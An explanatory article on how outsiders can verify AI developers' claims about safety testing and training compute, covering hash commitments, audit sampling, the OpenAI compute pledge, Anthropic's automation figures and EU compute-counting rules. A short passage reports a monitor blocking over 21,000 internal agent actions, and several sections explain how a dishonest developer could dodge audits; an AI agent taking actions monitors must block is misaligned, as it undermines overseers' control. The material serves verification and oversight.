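# How to verify what AI developers claim about safety and compute

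## What a verifiable claim is

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly make claims about how much computing power went into a model, what data they trained it on, which safety tests it passed, and how they protect it from theft. The companies hold most of the evidence for these claims. In AI governance, verification means that someone outside the company checks them. The checker may be a regulator, a hired auditor, a rival company or a foreign government. The methods come from accounting and arms control as much as from cryptography and chip design.

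Many readers will have met a sentence like this one in a launch announcement: "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release." An outsider who wants evidence for it needs to know quite a lot:

- which capabilities the developer counted as dangerous, and what result would have counted as a fail;
- that the model in the tests is the model on sale, and not an earlier version that the company went on changing;
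- who ran the tests, how long they had, and whether they could get past the model's habit of refusing harmful requests;
- that the developer published every result, including the ones that looked bad;
- that the tests ended before the release date;
- that the company is not running some other, more capable model that nobody tested.

Better wording would settle the first item, and good records would settle most of the others. The last item is harder to settle because inspecting the tested model cannot show that there is no second model.

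*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a verifiable claim, which is a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. A statement is falsifiable if it is precise enough that some finding would show it to be wrong. One of the paper's examples, a promise to follow data usage protocols that the company has already specified, meets this definition easily because anyone with access can compare the protocol with the practice. The last example on the list, a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, meets it much less well because it is hard to name a finding that would refute it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers' claims are often too vague for anyone to assess from public information.

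A claim does not have to be provable to count as verifiable under this definition. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that software or hardware meets a written requirement, and the result is certain if the assumptions hold. Some safety-critical industries require such proofs. Brundage and colleagues judged in 2020 that these techniques were in their infancy for machine learning. Real models were too large, some components were hard to describe mathematically, and the requirements were hard to write down (there is no formula for "lacks dangerous capabilities"). They therefore aim to show that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true, and they expect the attainable certainty to vary from claim to claim. The AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, grade audits of developers by how much confidence the audits provide.

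Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a framework from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, offers a way to get from evidence to a verdict. The claim might be a sentence in a developer's launch announcement, and the evidence might be the test logs. The argument connects the two, for instance by reasoning that a model which fails these tasks when an expert uses it would also fail for less skilled users. The argument can be bad even if the logs are genuine, so an outsider who has authenticated the logs still has to judge the argument.

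### Ten mechanisms from 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco that brought together people from universities, industry labs and civil society. The authors started with the broader subject of trust in AI development and narrowed it to verifiable claims while writing. They use "mechanism" to mean any process, system or approach that produces evidence about behaviour. They recommend work on ten mechanisms, which they chose partly because people at the workshop knew them well.

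| Group | Mechanism | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Independent auditors with privileged access assess the developer's claims |
| | Red team exercises | Testers take an attacker's view and look for flaws |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find and report problems |
| | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers publish cases of actual or possible harm, so that others know what to ask about |
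| Software | Audit trails | Logs record the steps by which a team built and ran a system |
| | Interpretability | Researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Techniques such as encrypted computation protect data and models during use |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips isolate sensitive data and can sign a statement of the software they run (attestation) |
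| | High-precision compute measurement | Developers account in detail for the computing power behind a project |
| | Compute support for academia | Public money gives researchers the machines to test industry's claims |

The ten mechanisms differ in kind. Audit trails and compute measurement produce evidence about one developer's conduct, while giving academics more computing power changes who can check that conduct. Several mechanisms were little more than proposals at the time. For compute measurement, the paper recommended that one or more labs try it in great detail on a single project and report the results. But its proposed use has held up well. An auditor who notices that a company owns more computing power than the audited project consumed can ask what the rest was used for.

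Brundage and colleagues did not think verification would be enough. They wrote that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A company's claim about its policy can also be true even if the policy is bad.

### Prover, verifier and four questions

A few basics about how developers make and run models are necessary here. A model consists mostly of its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers. *Training* is the process that sets them: a program feeds in data batch by batch and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is a *checkpoint*. *Inference* is the running of the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. Both activities are arithmetic on specialised chips, and the unit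 for counting it is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations behind a model. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account of what there is to check. It uses two terms from computer security. The *prover* is a company or government that makes a claim and tries, perhaps dishonestly, to show that it is true, and the *verifier* checks the claim. The prover first declares what large computing clusters it owns and what it does with them, and the declaration covers weights, data, code and intermediate results. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the scheme assumes technology that lets the verifier run tests on them without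 taking them away.

Starting from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Baker and colleagues then divide the verifier's job into four questions:

1. Did the prover do the declared work as stated?
2. Does that work have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test?
3. Do the declarations account for all large-scale use of the known data centres?
4. Are there large data centres or collections of chips that the prover has not declared?

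The first two questions concern declared compute and the last two undeclared compute. If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, it follows that the prover has made no large-scale use of AI compute that breaks the rules. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. The framework provides little assurance about smaller uses, and according to the paper, a frontier model might still do harm at a smaller scale.

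Broader claims take more work to verify. Verifying "We tested this model" requires answers to only the first two questions, while "We have no untested model of this size" requires answers to all four, because the verifier must rule out work that appears in no record. For a claim that broad, a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer, since a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. A prover could also split a violation, hiding part of it in a known data centre and part in a secret one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, for example setting the threshold for each question at half the overall one. They also describe six largely independent layers of evidence that could answer the questions.

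Question 2 has a limit that better technology will not remove. A verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model scored below some threshold on a risk test, but this does not show that the threshold has much to do with the risk. The paper treats that connection as an open problem.

### Fixing the record in advance

A prover who keeps its own records could rewrite them before an inspection. The standard defence is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing any part of the file gives a different one, and for a well-designed hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. If a prover hands over the hash now and the file later, the hash serves as a *commitment*, because the verifier can recompute it from the file and see whether the file has changed. For example, a developer could hand over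 the hash of a model's weights on the day of a safety test. If the verifier has a trustworthy way to hash the weights in service after launch, and the hashes match, the released model is the one that was tested.

Commitments suit this field because they reveal very little. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which devices on a data centre's external cables hash everything that goes in or out. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover stores the underlying data and must produce any piece of it on demand, in a separate facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier.

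One short hash can also stand for many files. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the person training a model hashes all the checkpoints from one epoch (one pass through the training data) into a Merkle tree. The program hashes the hashes together, level by level, until a single value, the root, remains. The root goes onto a tamper-evident ledger. Later the trainer can show that a checkpoint belonged to the set by producing it with a short chain of hashes, without producing the others.

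Committing to a record doesn't make it true. A developer can publish the hash of an invented training log as easily as that of a real one. The hash lets others detect later changes to the log, but someone still has to check whether its contents are accurate.

### How many checks are enough

Looking inside everything would often mean repeating the prover's work, so verifiers sample. Suppose a fraction p of the records is false. A record picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of hitting at least one false record is therefore

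1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records, which 3,200 random checks will catch about 96% of the time. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are enough for a million records or a trillion. To have a 95% chance of catching false records, a verifier needs 29 checks if 10% of the records are false, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. These numbers are close to 3/p, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

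The percentage sampled is a poor guide to the strength of an inspection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A client who samples 1% checks ten blocks and has about a 65% chance of detecting the alteration. With 10,000 blocks and the same percentages, the client would check 100 blocks and would almost certainly detect it.

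Sampling is poor at detecting small lies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proves that if m of N records are false and the verifier checks k different records, the probability of detection is at most km/N. When only one record is false, the verifier therefore has to check nearly all of them to be nearly certain of finding it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs that a language model ran as stated, gives an example. Its method draws three steps at random from 161 candidates, and if exactly one of these is false, the draw includes it 1.9% of the time. A stronger proof for each step would not help, because the false step is usually not selected. If the prover cheated on one step every time, a verifier would need 37 independent audits to have an even chance of catching it.

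So the method fits some claims much better than others. A company has to falsify a great many records to disguise a huge training run as ordinary customer traffic, but only one to alter an embarrassing result among several hundred safety tests.

The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample. A prover who knows which parts the verifier will examine can do those honestly and fake the rest, and then no number of checks helps. The prover must therefore commit before the sample is drawn, and open the selected records only afterward. Nguyen and colleagues take their random numbers from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on the ledger. They also acknowledge a weakness in revealing a fixed total of draws one epoch at a time. This could matter because a prover who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check what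 follows.

Even an unpredictable sample can miss a falsehood that lies between the records. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a prover presents segments of different training runs as one continuous run. Each segment is genuine and passes when the verifier reruns it. Only the few joins are false, and a random sample will rarely include one, so Baker and colleagues prefer to run tests that take little compute on every segment.

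Sampling a prover's declarations cannot reveal work it never declared, but a verifier can sample the hardware instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the verifier pick chips at random and look for traces of a forbidden training run. The chance that one pick succeeds is the chance that the chip took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged a snapshot of the weights. This calculation holds only if the verifier draws from a complete list of chips.

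## Writing a claim so that it can be checked

Hashes and random samples are of little use until the verifier knows what finding would count against the claim. Companies write most public statements for customers and journalists, so a verifier usually has to rewrite them first. The company should agree to the new wording before anyone looks at the evidence, so that it can't answer a bad result by saying it meant something else.

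A checkable claim needs these fields:

| Field | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| System | Which model, version or data centre the claim covers, ideally with a hash of the weights |
| Quantity and unit | What someone counted, and in what: FLOP, chip-hours, tasks, dollars |
| Denominator | What a percentage is a percentage of |
| Period | The dates between which the claim holds |
| Method | Who measured, with which tools and definitions |
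| Exclusions | What the count leaves out |
| Falsifier | The finding that both sides agree would make the claim false |
| Expiry | The date, or the change to the system, after which nobody should rely on the claim |

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opens by introducing the team and says that OpenAI is dedicating 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". It later says that this compute will be used over the next four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and that OpenAI expects many teams to contribute.

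OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share of a compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

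A reply came that summer, after five US senators wrote to the company. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20% of its computing resources into AI safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that the company had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company and not for one team. The chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this in a post the next day, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next*. By then the pledge existed in five versions:

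| Version | Purpose of the compute | 20% of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening lines (July 2023) | "This effort", straight after the new team's name | Compute secured to date | Unclear; the goal was to solve the problem within four years |
| Announcement, main text (July 2023) | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Compute secured to date | Next four years |
| Senators' question (2024) | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | None |
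| Kwon's letter (31 July 2024) | AI safety, across the company | Compute it had secured by July 2023 | Several years |
| Altman's post (1 August 2024) | Safety efforts, across the company | "The computing resources" | None |

The purpose is the most contested field. The main text of the announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it never reserved the compute for one team. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The 2024 version, "safety efforts across the company", would presumably include that existing work, so it is easier to satisfy than the 2023 version.

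The denominator makes a large difference too. "Secured to date" fixes it at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but leaves unclear whether chips on order count. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. The senators and Altman both left out the date, so their wording suggests a fifth of everything the company has.

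Nobody set a schedule either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. For the same annual capacity, the first schedule provides four times as much compute as the second. Under the third, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Kahn's reporting is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the Superalignment team received 20%. His sources were anonymous, but they agreed on this point, and Leike's public remarks fit their account. The reporting is weaker evidence against the wider pledge, because people who knew one team's budget may not have known what the rest of the company spent on alignment. The quarterly allocations would have largely settled the matter.

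OpenAI could have written something like "By 5 July of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027, the alignment projects listed in the appendix will have used at least 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, respectively, of the chip-hours that the chips we owned or rented on 5 July 2023 can supply in four years." This wording adopts the generous reading, in which alignment gets a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years. The first deadline would have fallen about six weeks after Kahn's article.

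### Anthropic's figure of 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers oversight of AI agents and allocation of compute. This claim fills in far more of the fields than OpenAI's pledge did.

Anthropic defined "leads" using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. (These automation levels are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels for audits.) At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February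 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, with 378 groups at the finest level. Claude then analyzed how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

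Anthropic's own product did the rating, and small errors in it could matter. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, at least 64% is just one level below AL4. If the evaluator wrongly rated one in ten true AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. Errors could also make the AL4 share look too low. Written records may be a poor guide anyway, since a researcher who spends a morning deciding what to try next may leave little trace of it in Slack.

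An outsider who wanted to repeat the measurement would need:

- access to the work records, and the rule by which Anthropic sampled them;
- the list of categories and the instructions for sorting tasks into them;
- the exact versions of Claude that did the research and the rating, with their prompts;
- the weighting, since 26% of task categories, of individual tasks and of working hours are three different quantities;
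- the basis of the February figure, and in particular whether it covers the same mix of tasks as the August one.

With these, the outsider could have people rate a fresh random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If every task counts equally, a sample of 400 would give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how far below 26% the estimate must fall to refute the claim. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same measure from their own data, with outside validation. Comparing companies would be harder, because each would probably sort and weight its tasks differently.

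Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor measures like this one with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. A recent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some idea of what the public might learn from this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at the company. (This differs from the 26%, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and speed up research very little if the other tasks are the slow ones.) METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it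 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where they have to rely on METR's judgement, although they cannot check that judgement against the redacted evidence. Even with access, METR remained uncertain, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a well-specified number can lose important details when other people repeat it. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives this as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", spent on "safety monitoring". This version omits the week, and its denominator, on a natural reading, also includes the compute that serves customers. A verifier should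 therefore work from the company's own wording.

### Facts, procedures, properties and intentions

The right evidence depends on what kind of thing the company is claiming.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" | Logs, chip inventories and electricity records that agree with one another; repeated samples of the work |
| Procedure | "Outside experts tested the model before release" | Dated records, contracts, and the experts' own account |
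| Property | "The model cannot plan a cyberattack" | Test results, and serious attempts by skilled people to prove the claim wrong |
| Intention | "We will pause training if the model reaches level Y" | A written trigger, a named decision-maker, money set aside, past conduct |

It is easy to use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. For example, records may prove that a test took place, which is a claim about a procedure, without showing whether the model is safe, which is a claim about a property.

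"The model cannot plan a cyberattack" is also a claim of absence. Repeated failures can't prove it, although a single success would refute it. A model that fails 300 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for sampling records. This bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for prompts that the testers did not try.

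Anthropic's figures on its own agents raise the same problem. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checked every action of the agents on the company's most-used internal platform. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. The count covers only what the monitor caught. To estimate what it missed, someone could plant harmful actions and see how many got through. Checking a claim that no agent in the company works unmonitored would also require a full list of the other platforms.

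Intentions are hard to verify for a different reason: they concern events that have not happened yet. If the model never reaches level Y, nobody finds out whether the company would have paused. If it does, the company itself may decide whether Y has been reached, just when it has the most to lose by pausing. Beforehand, a verifier can check whether Y has a numerical definition, how often anyone measures it, who can order the pause, and whether the company must give notice before it changes the policy. Authority mattered at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said that when co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, Superalignment lost the only person with enough influence to win it compute. Where possible, the verifier should ask for dated milestones, because each becomes a claim of fact when its date arrives.

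### A vague claim rewritten

The announcement "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release" might look like this with every field filled in. The company and numbers are invented.

> Between 3 and 21 March 2027, Example Labs ran the 240 tasks in version 2.1 of its biology and cyberattack test set on Example-4, the model it released on 2 April. It also ran them on a copy that it had retrained not to refuse harmful requests. It gave the auditor hashes of both sets of weights on 2 March. Each model had web access, a code interpreter and ten attempts per task. A task counts as solved if any attempt meets the written marking scheme. On 1 February the company set the failure threshold at 48 solved tasks (20%) for either model. The released model solved 9 tasks (3.8%) and the retrained copy solved 31 (12.9%). The auditor has the full results, including those of two earlier runs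 that the company stopped because of software faults. The tests did not cover images or languages other than English. This statement is false if the weights in service on 2 April do not match the hash, if the company left out any test run, or if either model solved 48 or more tasks when marked correctly. It expires on 21 March 2028, or as soon as the company changes the weights or gives the model new tools.

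Most of this statement consists of facts and procedures that an auditor with access can check. It leaves out the property that readers probably care about most, that the model could not help someone cause serious harm. To conclude this from 31 solved tasks out of 240, the company has to argue that the tasks resemble what an attacker would need to do and that 20% is a sensible threshold. The claim that Example Labs is not using a more capable model needs a separate statement, which should begin with a list of every model the company runs and the compute each one used.

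## Counting training compute

A tamper-proof counter of operations on AI chips would make it simple to list every model a company runs and the compute behind each, but engineers have so far only proposed such counters. Developers therefore estimate each model's training compute, and outsiders make their own estimates from what developers disclose. In the European Union the result has legal consequences, because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate the number, one starting from the model and one from the hardware.

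### From the model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are, for this purpose, the same thing as its weights. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backward through the network to find out how it should change each parameter. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. Adding these up gives the usual rule of thumb:

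training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's annex processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total.

The rule needs an adjustment for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised blocks ("experts"). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its public database of AI models, counts only the experts active for a given token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them per token, a checker who uses the full trillion in the calculation will overstate the compute twentyfold.

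The rule also leaves out most of *attention*, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. The Commission treats the omitted compute as negligible for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

### From the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

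Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never has to wait for data. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the training work achieves. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30 to 50% for large training runs. If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission has the provider calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results.

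Developers usually measure utilisation from throughput, dividing the number of tokens the system processes per second by the number it could process at peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets out this method and calculates 49% utilisation for an early Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Meta had reported that 2,048 chips processed about 380 tokens per second each, and that 1.4 trillion tokens took approximately 21 days. A checker can confirm that these figures agree without counting any FLOP, since 2,048 × 380 tokens per second for 21 days comes to 1.4 trillion.

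### Both estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is one of the few large models with enough published figures for both calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, a dense design, up to 16,384 H100 chips and a utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Meta's model card adds that training took 30.84 million chip-hours. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format used for Meta's utilisation figures.

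| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | The same with 0.43 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The model card gives the token count only as "15T+". The more exact figure of 15.6 trillion fits the compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Meta's paper, but Meta probably calculated that budget with the same rule of thumb, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

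The hardware estimate is 10 to 25% higher than the model-based estimate. Attention probably explains a good part of the difference. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more per token than the rule of thumb. At that rate, all 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the bottom of the hardware range. Meta also trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens in one stage, where attention would have taken a much larger share of the compute.

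The published figures also cover different work. The token count is for pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The chip-hours are the total for training the model, so they may include fine-tuning. They may also include time that Meta lost to crashes and restarts, whereas the 38 to 43% utilisation describes chips that are busy training. The two estimates would be equal if utilisation averaged 34.5% over all the reported hours.

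An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would have to use Epoch AI's typical range for utilisation, which would give an estimate of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What belongs in the total

Deciding which work counts as training can change the number far more than the choice of formula. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly updates its parameters. It applies the rule as follows:

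| Activity | Treatment in the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it because it updates the parameters |
| Training reward models and other helper models | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Leave out if the only benefit was what people learned |
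| Merging models, or starting from existing weights | Add the compute that produced the earlier weights |
| Number format | Count all operations equally, whatever their precision |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Leave out |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | Leave out |

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has generated. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter. If the generating model is as large as the new one and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on, so generation makes up more than three-quarters of the total. Publishing the data set would apparently remove the generation compute from the count, since the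 Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a program scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. These attempts are a form of synthetic data, so the rule on discarded samples should apply to them, but the Commission does not say so explicitly. A provider that counted only the parameter updates would miss about a quarter of the operations if training used every attempt once, and more if it discarded some. The omission used to matter little because pretraining took most of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the budget for its R1 model on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

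*Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the larger model and 5 × 10²⁴ for the smaller one, including the compute to generate the larger model's outputs. The smaller model stays under the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a training run well above it.

To apply the rule on number formats, a checker must know which format the developer used. The H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, so the same chip-hours can yield twice as many operations. Epoch AI mentions a small medical model, MedBERT, whose developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. That missing information alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

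Repeated operations cause a similar problem. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which is presumably why a training-time formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* uses 8 where the usual rule has 6. A counter on the chip would include the repeats, so its reading could be a third higher than the number the Commission wants. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the details that any compute accounting scheme has to handle.

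The Commission lets a provider use any method that in the provider's "best judgement" is accurate to within 30% of the number it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. The two hardware estimates for Llama, at 38% and 43% utilisation, are within 30% of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The margin matters more near the threshold, because a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵.

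### What a checker can compare

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, and that regulators treat a large difference between them as a reason to investigate. They also point out that there is no standard method for measuring compute across different kinds of models and training.

An example in the Commission's annex shows how such a comparison works. "Model H" is a language model with about a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, but no other model in the annex was trained on more than 36 trillion. A checker with only the hardware estimate would have missed this discrepancy. The chips may have run well below 50% utilisation, or the hours may include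 other work, such as running a larger parent model for distillation.

Two matching estimates show only that a developer's numbers are consistent, because the developer supplied all of them. Utilisation is the easiest number to adjust. A company that hid a fifth of its training tokens could report 32% where the true figure was 40%, and both estimates would give the same, smaller total. To catch this, a verifier would need to know what utilisation a given model should reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the verifier needs evidence from outside the developer's calculation.

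**Cloud records.** A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, because it bills for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware-level mechanisms, rates these records as usable today. But each provider has records only for its own machines, so if a customer spreads a run over several providers, none of them can see all of it. A developer that trains on its own clusters, as Meta did with Llama 3, has no cloud bill.

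**Chip counts.** 16,384 chips have to run for 78 days without a break to supply 30.84 million chip-hours. Purchase records or an inspection could show whether a company had that many chips for that long. This gives an upper limit on the total compute, but the limit is often well above the amount used for training. Meta's cluster held about 24,000 chips, so roughly a third were free for other work, and a chip count cannot show what those chips were used for.

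**Electricity.** At the H100's rated 700 watts, the chips alone would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours over the reported hours. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by a little under 1.1 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 43 gigawatt-hours at full power. A utility bill showing far less electricity than that would suggest that the declared run did not happen as stated, although chips don't always draw their rated power. A bill showing far more would need an explanation, but as Ansari notes, power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

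The model card also gives carbon emissions, including 8,930 tonnes for the 405B model. Dividing each model's emissions by its chip-hours times 700 watts gives about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for all three models in the family. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, so they cannot independently confirm the chip-hours.

### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute even when a developer publishes nothing. Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it preferably counts operations from the model's design, or else estimates compute from the hardware. If neither method works, it fits a curve to the benchmark scores of models with known compute and uses it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. These last estimates assume that compute predicts benchmark scores, so they cannot be used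 as evidence that it does, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from such analyses.

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to each entry, and each label stands for a 90% range:

| Label | Range | An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | About 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶ |

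Epoch AI gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. An estimate this imprecise could reveal that a developer understated its compute a hundredfold, but not that it understated it by half. It often cannot show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold.

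Most leading closed models of 2026 fall at this end of the scale, because their developers generally don't disclose parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. Erben and colleagues had the same problem when they looked at reasoning models in 2025. Only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

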